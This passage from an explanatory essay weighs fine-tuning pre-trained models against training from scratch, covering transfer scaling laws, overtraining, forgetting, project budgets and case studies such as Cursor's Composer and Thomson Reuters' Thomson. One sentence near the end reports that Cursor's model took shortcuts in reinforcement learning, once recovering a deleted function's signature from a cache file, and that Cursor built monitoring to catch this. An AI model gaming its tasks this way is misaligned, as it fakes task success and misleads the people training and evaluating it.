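Here L is the loss after fine-tuning, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because no model can predict text perfectly. A, a and b are also constants, and G is the transfer gap. As pre-training goes on, A · p^−a shrinks towards zero while G stays the same, so G is the part of the loss that fine-tuning data can reduce but more pre-training of the same kind cannot.

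Barnett used Pythia, a family of research models whose developers saved copies throughout pre-training. He took 15 copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, from 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens into pre-training, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets. The largest of these 750 runs used only 1,100 tokens, so together they took about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the speed in the earlier worked example, one GPU would do that much arithmetic in under two minutes.

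| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |

For the invented encyclopedia, the fitted pre-training term A · p^−a falls from about 5.0 at the earliest copy to 0.05 at the last, while G remains at 2.57. Pre-training the same model for longer could therefore lower the sum in brackets by at most another 2%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would reduce the avoidable part of the loss by about 25%. For the mathematics papers, further pre-training could still lower this sum by about 20%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would reduce the avoidable part of the loss by only about 13%. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore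 lean towards buying data for the encyclopedia and towards a better pre-trained model for the mathematics papers.

The cat genome shows why G is not a simple measure of distance. DNA has little in common with English prose, yet its gap is slightly smaller than that of the Enron emails, some of which were in Pythia's pre-training data. Barnett explains that the genome contains little that the model could learn, as its high irreducible loss suggests. If so, even a poorly prepared model would soon reach that loss.

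Barnett's formula also can't replace the one from Hernandez and colleagues. When it is solved for the amount of data an untrained model would need, the result is the same multiple of the fine-tuning data however much of it there is, which contradicts the decline in the Python experiments. For the encyclopedia, that multiple is an absurd 10¹⁶ or so. Barnett trained no model from random weights, so the formula isn't constrained by any results from untrained models. It is better suited to judging whether pre-training or fine-tuning data is the bottleneck, though even there the evidence comes from one model size and less than two pages of text per run.

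### Measured savings in materials science and robotics

In materials science, an interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, and every configuration (one arrangement of the atoms) needs its own computationally intensive calculation. Several groups have pre-trained such models on large databases of many materials, so that others can fine-tune them for a single material.

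*Fine-tuning foundation models of materials interatomic potentials with frozen transfer learning* (Radova, Stark and colleagues, 2025) compares how much data fine-tuning and training from scratch need to model hydrogen reacting on copper surfaces. The base model came from MACE-MP, a widely used family of pre-trained models. Fine-tuned on 664 configurations, it was about as accurate as a model trained from scratch on 3,376, roughly five times as many. On a titanium alloy, fine-tuning was also more accurate when data was scarce, but the two methods performed similarly once they had more than 40% of the 8,507 available structures, or about 3,400.

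In the copper comparison, unlike that of Hernandez and colleagues, the two models differed in size. The from-scratch model was small and built for the task, and computed the forces for one configuration in 60 milliseconds on a single processor core. The fine-tuned model took 390 milliseconds. Simulating the reaction takes tens of thousands of runs, each with many such computations, so the extra computing time offsets part of the saving in data. Radova and colleagues reduced the computing time by having the fine-tuned model label 2,200 new configurations and training a much simpler model on them. The simpler model took 23 milliseconds, with only a slightly larger root-mean-square force error.

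Hedin and Klarbring (2026), in *Barocaloric phase transformation from data efficient fine-tuning of machine learned interatomic potentials*, worked with far smaller sets. They studied ammonium sulfate, a possible cooling material whose crystal structure changes with temperature. The errors below are in meV/Å, a unit of force:

| Configurations | Force error, from scratch | Force error, fine-tuned |
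|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 37 |
| 100 | 41 | 21 |

Ten configurations with fine-tuning gave a lower error than a hundred without it. The result was similar for the main purpose, simulating the change of structure. Fine-tuned models reproduced the change with as few as 5 to 10 configurations, while models trained from scratch succeeded with 50 but failed with 25. Here too, the gap narrows with more data, as the error of models trained from scratch falls from 3.5 times that of fine-tuned models at 10 configurations to 1.9 times at 100.

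A third comparison found hardly any saving for two of the three model families it tested. In *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) compared fine-tuned models with models of the same size trained from scratch, using seven materials. With 200 or 2,000 configurations, two of the families, including MACE, were at least as accurate from scratch as after fine-tuning, and often slightly more accurate. The third, GRACE, was considerably less accurate from scratch. At 2,000 configurations, the errors approached the uncertainty of the quantum-mechanical calculations themselves, so the small lead for training from scratch means little.

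It isn't obvious why the results differ so much. Radova and colleagues also used the small MACE-MP model and had several hundred configurations, so the type of base model and the amount of data don't seem to fully explain the difference. The studies also used different materials and chose configurations in different ways. Hänseroth and Dreßler took theirs at regular intervals from simulations of a single material, which may make them easier to learn from scratch, though that is a guess. Pre-training may still reduce the data needed when configurations are better chosen. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a study in which fine-tuning needed less data than training from scratch on configurations chosen because a model was uncertain about them.

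The saving can also depend on which measure is used to compare the models. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a MACE model on 200 configurations of molybdenum disulfide, which reduced its force error from 510 to 39 meV/Å. But the model still gave the wrong energy profile for a sulfur atom jumping into a neighbouring gap in the crystal. Only the models trained on 2,000 configurations got the profile right, whether they were fine-tuned or trained from scratch, so the experiment detected no saving in data for that purpose.

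In robotics, the examples are demonstrations of a person guiding a robot through a task. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares models pre-trained on many tasks with models trained on a single task. Across five simulated tasks, the fine-tuned models needed less task-specific data to perform about as well as the single-task models.

The amount of data that pre-training saves probably depends on the base model. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six pre-trained robot models in simulation. They didn't train a model from scratch for comparison, but two of the models, π0 and π0.5, share an architecture and differ mainly in their pre-training. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 75% of trials after 25 demonstrations, while π0 reached 63% after 50. With all 432 demonstrations, both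 succeeded about 97% of the time, so comparing them only on the full dataset would have missed the difference.

### Testing whether more data is worth buying

A developer can't safely apply a factor from any of these studies, and measuring a new one is hard. If pre-training replaces 100 times the developer's data, confirming it takes a from-scratch run on about 100 times that data, which the developer doesn't have. But usually the developer only needs to know whether to pay for more examples. Hernandez and colleagues suggest testing this by fine-tuning on 1% and on 10% of the existing data before collecting more. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, the two extra runs add only 11% to the compute of the run on all the data.

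In an invented example, the loss is 2.0 with 1% of the data, 1.6 with 10% and 1.4 with all of it. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. If the loss follows a power law down to a floor, as in Barnett's formula, each tenfold increase lowers it by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction, here half. Ten times the present data would therefore lower the loss by about another 0.1, to 1.3, and the developer can compare that reduction with the price of the extra examples.

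In a second step, Hernandez and colleagues fine-tune models of different sizes on the full dataset. This shows how much model size would make up for the missing data. If doubling the size of the base model also lowers the loss by 0.1, the larger model is probably the better choice.

The test becomes unreliable with small datasets. One per cent of 1,000 examples is ten, and the result depends heavily on which ten are chosen, so the run is worth repeating with several random selections. The developer should also score each run on the task itself as well as on the loss, because for the sulfur atom a low force error at 200 configurations would have wrongly suggested that there was enough data.

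## When starting from existing weights stops paying

The saving from pre-training shrinks as the amount of fine-tuning data grows, and with enough data a small fine-tuned model can end up worse than the same network trained from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, suggesting that pre-training hardens the weights so that they adapt poorly to new data.

Pre-training hurt the smallest models when they had enough Python to train on. With more than about 100 million characters of it, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than after pre-training. Once a small model had nearly as much Python as it could benefit from, pre-training had the same effect as removing some of the Python. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small fine-tuned models failed to match those trained from scratch.

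The result may not carry over to the much larger models that people fine-tune today, which Hernandez and colleagues think may behave differently. They also used settings tuned for training on English text from random weights, and didn't look for settings that would help the ossified models. A developer who sees a from-scratch run beat a fine-tuned one should therefore try other learning rates before giving up on the pre-trained weights.

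With plentiful data, a model trained from scratch can also catch up with a pre-trained one. He, Girshick and Dollár showed this for object detection in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018). Networks that started from random weights became about as accurate as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they had to train for longer. Pre-training saved time without raising the final accuracy. Comparing the networks at the same step, before the from-scratch ones had caught up, would have wrongly suggested that pre-training made them more accurate in the end.

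Language models trained from scratch can also catch up with fine-tuned ones, but it takes a lot of text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 130 single-language models from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) they had trained on many languages, and compared this with training on one language from scratch. Fine-tuning was better below about 144 billion tokens, and training from scratch was better above about 283 billion. The billion-token fine-tune priced earlier is far below both figures.

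The sign to look for is a from-scratch loss that is still falling when the fine-tuned loss has levelled off.

### A domain far from the base model's data

A well-known example of training from scratch is PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model that Gu and colleagues trained on biomedical text alone in 2020. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) cite it as evidence that training from scratch can beat continued pre-training when unlabelled domain text is abundant. Training from scratch also lets the developer choose a new vocabulary, so that a common drug name can be a single token. Continued pre-training normally keeps the old vocabulary, which may split the name into several tokens.

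Peña and Herbold tested whether the same holds for the text that programmers write around code, such as bug reports and forum questions. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of this text and masked the code in it. They continued pre-training existing models on it and trained the same architectures from scratch with new vocabularies. They compared the two approaches at equal numbers of tokens and at equal compute, not counting the compute originally used to train the existing models.

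Models that reused existing weights almost always beat those trained from scratch. The from-scratch models usually did much worse on both software-engineering and general-language tasks, and were competitive only when they were small and trained on many tokens. But continued pre-training improved little on the unmodified models, and most of its gains were inconclusive. For this domain, a developer could probably have used a general model without further pre-training.

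The larger from-scratch models in this experiment were unlikely to do well because they had so little training data. The largest had 3.2 billion parameters and was trained on at most 3.3 billion tokens, or about one per parameter, while a common rule for making the best use of a compute budget is about 20. The smallest BERT model was trained on up to 11.7 billion tokens, more than 100 per parameter. The experiment is good evidence that a developer with a few billion tokens should not train a multi-billion-parameter model from scratch, but it provides little evidence about what a developer with 60 billion tokens should do.

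Continued pre-training can also make a model worse at predicting text from the target domain. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, cites work by Öncel and colleagues (2024) in which this sometimes happened. A developer can detect the problem by setting aside some domain text and measuring the model's loss on it before and during the run. If the loss isn't falling, training on more of the same material is unlikely to be worth the cost.

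### Base models with a great deal of pre-training

A base model with more pre-training usually performs better at first, but further training may then improve it more slowly. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained each base model on ordinary web text, then either trained it further on code or mathematics, or "grew" it into a larger model and trained that on more web text. One way to grow a model is stacking, which copies its layers and places the copies on top.

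For a given model size, the loss after the second stage follows

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. A, E and the three α's are positive constants fitted to the results. The factor D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller as the base model trains for longer, so the second stage starts from a lower loss. The interaction term, α₃ log D₁, works in the other direction. It brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each additional second-stage token lowers the loss by less.

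Liew and Kato's fit across model sizes gives α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003 for stacking. For a base model trained on 10 billion tokens, the exponent is

−0.119 + 0.003 × 23.0 ≈ −0.050

and ten times as much second-stage data removes about 11% of the part of the loss that depends on data. After 100 billion tokens of pre-training, it removes about 9%. For continued pre-training on code, α₃ is only 0.001, and the figure is about 21% in both cases. A separate fit to their 0.1-billion-parameter model gives a larger effect for code, 12% against 10%, so the size of the penalty for continued pre-training is uncertain.

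Liew and Kato found that a model trained from scratch eventually overtook one grown by stacking. They grew a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1 billion parameters and compared it with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on the same number of second-stage tokens. The grown model was ahead at first, however long its base had trained, but its progress slowed. The comparison leaves out the tokens spent on the base model, which suits a developer who gets the base for free. For a developer who has to pay for the base, growing it looks even worse. Liew and Kato report no such overtaking for continued pre-training on code or mathematics.

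The formula also predicts a second crossover, between base models. Collecting the powers of D₁ gives D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ log D₂), so once log D₂ exceeds α₁/α₃, a base model with less pre-training should end up with the lower loss. Liew and Kato did not confirm this. They trained the grown 1-billion-parameter model on up to 258 billion second-stage tokens, and the base with 74 billion tokens of pre-training still finished slightly ahead of the one with 9 billion (a loss of 2.162 against 2.166). In a much smaller model, trained for far longer relative to its size, the differences were within the noise. The published constants are also too imprecise to locate the crossover. For stacking, where α₁ is 0.087, they put the crossover at about 4 trillion tokens, but the rounding of α₃ alone allows anything from about 60 billion to more than 1,000 trillion.

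In both continued pre-training and stacking, base models with more pre-training had larger gradients in the second stage. Most training software logs gradient size, so a developer can easily check it, but they need several checkpoints of the same model to tell what counts as large.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a more direct loss when fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open research model, on a set of assistant conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pre-training brought no benefit for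 this purpose.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline after longer pre-training to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models they had trained, the damage increased with the number of pre-training tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so at some point the damage from that change outweighs what the extra pre-training added. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also leave the new task only partly learned. They chose the best learning rate for each OLMo checkpoint, so a poor learning rate for the later checkpoints probably doesn't explain the result.

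They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the small model's decline began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens before it began. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, which is not far from that.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that later checkpoints lose more of their general abilities in fine-tuning. Developers normally lower, or decay, the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and they conclude that this decay drives the problem more than the number of tokens alone. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, the loss of abilities jumped just when the rate began to fall. Rofin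 and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still saw sensitivity grow with the number of tokens, so decay may be only part of the explanation.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without learning rate decay. Their results support Rofin and colleagues. Without decay, the 1-billion and 8-billion models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best alternative before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points above it afterwards. The gains are small, and only whoever does the pre-training can choose to skip the decay. However, someone fine-tuning an open-weight model can use a checkpoint from before the decay if its owner has published one.

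Heavily trained models can still be a good choice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends far more pre-training than usual for a given model size when users will sample many answers to each question, because a smaller model uses less compute per sample. But picking a base model by its own benchmark scores is unreliable. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), too, the model that was best after pre-training was not always the best after fine-tuning.

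### Abilities lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on assistant conversations, and all four got worse on six tests of general ability. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates declined more on these tests. They advise using the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task.

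The damage varies a lot from one fine-tuned model to another. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base models with the versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They asked each for 100 facts about the areas of places, several times over, and took the most common answer:

| Model | Base model correct | Instruction-tuned correct, same kind of prompt |
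|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 88% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% |

For the larger Gemma 3 model, at least one sample contained the right answer for 95% of the questions before tuning and 69% after, so choosing better among the tuned model's answers could not have recovered all the missing facts. Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions, which makes the scores slightly too high. The comparison also covers everything the developers did between the two versions, so it can't show which part of the training caused the drop. Still, a developer who needs a model to recall facts may be better off starting from the base version.

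The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data, or similar general data, into the new training set. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* cites experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) in which replay preserved earlier abilities during continued pre-training. Replay takes extra compute because the model has to process the old data too. If a quarter of the tokens are replay, as in one of Liew and Kato's variants, the same amount of new data needs 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as many tokens, and the billion-token run priced earlier at $64 would cost about $85. Liew and Kato measured only the loss on the new domain, so their runs don't show how much forgetting this share prevents. Owners of open-weight models often don't publish their training data, so the developer has to find a substitute.

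Merging takes less compute. It combines the weights of the newly trained model with those of another version that still has the lost ability. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) applied merging to German medical models of 7 to 24 billion parameters after continued pre-training, which restored their ability to follow instructions. The merged models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages, so models need to be tested again after merging.

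A developer who controls pre-training can instead include the domain data from the start. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pre-trained with a small share of chemistry data throughout had a lower loss after fine-tuning, on both chemistry and general text, than models given chemistry data only in fine-tuning. A larger share worked better. But this requires a new pre-training run, which gives up the savings expected from fine-tuning.

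### What to measure in a pilot

The first step is to score the unmodified base model on the target task and on every other ability the finished model has to keep. Khalil and Mourad's test is a useful pattern for checking those other abilities, since it needs about 100 questions with known answers and one GPU-hour per model. If the base model is already good enough at the target task, the developer can stop here.

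Next, fine-tune on 1%, 10% and all of the available data, as in the test for whether more data is worth buying, and train the same architecture from scratch on the same three sets. Every run should continue until its loss on unseen data stops falling, because stopping early favours the pre-trained model. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Share of the data | Loss, fine-tuned | Loss, from scratch | Gap |
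|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The gap halves with each tenfold increase in data, so even ten times the present data would leave the from-scratch model 0.15 behind. This developer should fine-tune. If the gap had closed or reversed at 100% of the data, the developer would have needed to repeat the fine-tuning with other learning rates and then compare the prices of the two full runs.

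If the full-size model is too large to train from scratch even once, the developer can run this comparison on a smaller model of the same type. Training from scratch will look better there than it would at full size, because the amount of data transferred from pre-training grows with model size. It is therefore fairly safe to act on the result if fine-tuning wins, but if training from scratch wins, the comparison needs to be repeated on a larger model.

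If fine-tuning does better, a team can fine-tune two or three base models on the 10% set, including an earlier checkpoint if one is available, and rank them by their scores. It can then train the best one at several learning rates, record both the target score and the scores on the abilities to keep, and choose the lowest rate that reaches the target. If the model still loses too much of those abilities at that rate, the team can repeat the run with replay data as a quarter of the training mix and a third more compute.

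If training from scratch is the better option, a team should check that it has enough text for the full-sized model before committing. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model 140 billion.

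## How to count the cost of a whole project

A team that fine-tunes a model usually pays for many runs besides the one it keeps, and for a lot of work that isn't training at all. Suppose a developer adapts the 6.9-billion-parameter model priced earlier, using a billion tokens of specialist text and labelled examples, so that each full run costs $64. The hours and wages in this budget are invented:

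| Item | First time | Again, with a new base model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model: three candidates, each fine-tuned on 10% of the data | $19 | $19 |
| Data: experts recheck 2,000 doubtful labels, 6 minutes each at $100 an hour | $20,000 | $0 |
| Trial runs: 20 | $1,280 | $1,280 |
| Final run | $64 | $64 |
| Evaluation: two experts each mark 500 answers, 6 minutes per answer | $10,000 | $10,000 |
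| Staff: two engineers at $15,000 a month each, for three months, then for one | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | about $121,400 | about $41,400 |

The final fine-tuning run accounts for about 0.05% of the first total. Pre-training the base model would cost $35,000, which is 550 times the cost of the fine-tuning run. If the developer also had to pay for that, and nothing else changed, the whole project would cost about 1.3 times as much. In practice, pre-training would also need its own experiments and staff.

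### The work around the run

Choosing a base model can take little training if the developer has good tests. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a changing state. It also considered how efficiently each model would run in the product.

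Data often causes more trouble. The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to do some of its investors' routine sorting, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an executive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that models trained on labels from non-experts performed poorly, and that many of the labels were wrong. Having experts check every label would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the flawed labels, had it label the same examples, and sent experts only the examples where the two labels differed. This finds random errors well, but it could miss mistakes the labellers made consistently, because the model would learn them too.

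In the two companies' own evaluation, the finished model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model they tested, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. These figures come from The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, which notes that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. The article doesn't give the training cost or the number of hours the investors spent, so readers can't tell whether the project paid for itself. Expert-written instructions, a cheaper option than training, closed much of the gap by raising the frontier models from about 50% with a basic prompt to the mid-70s. That was still below the 80% Bridgewater's team had set as the minimum for trustworthy use, but it might be enough for somebody else.

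Trial runs are cheaper on a small model. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. If this pattern holds beyond three versions, a team can compare recipes for continued pre-training by their loss and run reinforcement learning only once.

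Evaluation can take more expert time than a budget like the one above allows. Thomson Reuters, a legal and tax publisher, adapted two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models into a family called Thomson. According to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), senior lawyers worked full-time for months on rubrics, which list what a correct answer to a hard legal question must contain. Lawyers also spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of model outputs. The company's technical report, *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, reports 20 internal benchmarks with more than 11,000 expert-prepared test items.

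Experts also disagree, and reducing the disagreement takes time. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal benchmark where three experts scored the same answers out of ten, with an average deviation of nearly two points. A model trained on such scores learns a blend of the three experts' standards. Thomson Reuters therefore trained its annotators on worked examples and measured their agreement continuously.

When a better base model comes out and a team switches to it, the corrected data and the tests mostly carry over, but the team has to repeat the trial runs, the final run and the marking of answers. In the invented budget, this second round costs about a third of the first. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), Thomson Reuters has changed the model underneath Thomson many times, and the software company C3 AI has repeated its process over five generations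 of open models.

### The share of compute that goes into final runs

Developers who pre-train their own models also spend most of their compute on other things. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models:

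| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The costs of the final runs are estimates. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated FLOP to dollars, using a range of assumptions about GPU efficiency and rental prices. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

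The exact shares are therefore uncertain. For one MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, the estimate runs from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. The OpenAI figure depends on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. It also depends on how Epoch AI treated $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion spent in 2024. Assuming three years would raise total R&D compute to $6 billion and make the share for final runs 8%.

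The cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive of OpenAI's models in the estimate, is also uncertain. Epoch assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion. Even at the high end, final runs would still be a minority of the spending.

The shares are of the cost in dollars. Experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail and processors sit idle between runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost.

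Someone who downloads a base model benefits from the failed experiments as well as the final run, so the cost of the final run alone understates what they received. At OpenAI's ratio, repeating the whole process would cost about ten times as much as the final run. But fine-tuning involves failed experiments too, and the cost of fine-tuning has to include them.

Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can read publications, train on the outputs of leading models, or know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. I would put the cost of a from-scratch project between one and ten times the cost of the final run, nearer the lower end for a model that copies known methods.

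### A from-scratch model and an adapted one

Arcee AI, a small American company, trained the model Trinity Large from scratch. The figures for Trinity Large come from a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, and those for Thomson's larger version come from Chen and colleagues.

| | Trinity Large | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Main training | 33 days of pre-training on 2,048 Nvidia B300s | three weeks for all stages, on up to 256 Nvidia B200s at once |
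| GPU-hours | about 1.62 million | about 88,000 |
| People | about 30 in the whole company | at most three dozen on the technical team |
| Reported budget | roughly $20 million | about $40 million |

The from-scratch run took about 18 times as many GPU-hours, but the project's reported budget was half as large. The budgets don't show that training from scratch is cheaper, because they cover different things and the models are not equally good. According to Mint, Trinity Large trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many leading benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that Thomson competes with recent frontier models on their own test suite.

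Mint doesn't break down Arcee's $20 million. Chen and colleagues put Thomson's final run at under $450,000, or at most about $5.10 per GPU-hour. At that price, Arcee's 33 days of pre-training would cost $8.3 million. That leaves nearly $12 million for other work, perhaps including the 4.5-billion-parameter model that Arcee trained first. The 33 days don't include any training after pre-training.

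The final run accounted for about 1% of the $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent. Chen and colleagues' total includes staff, compute, payments to experts and partnerships with vendors, and they write that most of it went into research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. Thomson Reuters says the same sum covered "talent and compute". The two-year period comes from Lorica's interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, so all three accounts come from the company.

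Compute can be only a small part of the total. Chen and colleagues worked on Thomson for three months after their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B, and never had more than 368 GPUs. Even if they had run all of them nonstop for 90 days, they would have used 795,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 million at the same price. Thirty people at a hypothetical $300,000 a year each would cost $18 million over two years.

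A company starting with nothing would also get less for $40 million. Thomson Reuters already had about 1,500 attorney-editors and a large legal archive, of which it has used less than 10% for continued pre-training. In 2024 it had bought Safe Sign Technologies, the start-up whose team built Thomson. Neither the archive nor the acquisition appears in Chen and colleagues' list of costs.

The project raised the average score on the company's tests from 73.0 for Qwen to 78.5 for Thomson, though the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Hron told Lorica that Thomson accounts for 5 to 10% of model use in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals, so the company still pays for other models. Whether $40 million was a good price depends largely on how many later models reuse the work. Chen and colleagues expect the process to run much faster now that it exists, but they don't estimate what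 the next round will cost.

### When most of the compute comes after the base model

Cursor's Composer models show that building on existing weights doesn't always save much compute. After users discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, as The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base, Cursor's product page attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the base accounts for the rest, Cursor's own training used this many times the compute of the base:

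Composer 2: 75 ÷ 25 = 3

Composer 2.5: 85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7

If Cursor had also pre-trained the base model, its training compute would have been a third higher for Composer 2 and about 18% higher for Composer 2.5. In the billion-token example, pre-training the base would have raised training compute 550-fold.

These shares come only from Cursor, which gives no absolute amounts. Robinson gave his figure while answering criticism that Cursor had not disclosed the base model, and a high share for its own training made the company look better. His figure also refers to the final model, so it probably leaves out Cursor's trial runs and the experiments behind Kimi K2.5.

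Reinforcement learning on this scale needs a supply of new problems as well as GPUs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model sometimes took shortcuts, once recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, so Cursor also had to build monitoring that caught them.

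Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. If Composer 2.5's total includes pre-training its base model, pre-training a base like Kimi K2.5 would take about 1.5% of the new budget. Reusing weights would then save little of the total compute, and a developer may prefer to choose its own architecture and pre-training data.

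### Weeks against years in weather forecasting

The 2025 *Nature* paper on Aurora, a model of weather and other environmental conditions, compares staff time: the weeks a small team needed to fine-tune the model for a new task and the years conventional forecasting models take to develop.

This comparison combines the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of replacing a conventional forecasting model, which calculates the weather from physical equations, with Aurora, which learns from data. Part of the difference would therefore remain if the team trained a separate network from scratch for each task. The figure of weeks also leaves out the time spent building and pre-training Aurora, and the decades of work behind its training data, much of which came from conventional models. The figure is useful to someone who already has Aurora and suitable data, but it doesn't measure how much time pre-trained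 weights save over random ones.

### Dependence on the supplier

A base model's licence determines what the developer may do with it, such as whether they may sell the result or must credit the original. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention Kimi in its launch post, which one of Cursor's founders later called a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor was using the model under a commercial partnership arranged through Fireworks AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. So an open-weight base can still come with a contract, and a developer should read the terms before spending money on data and trial runs.

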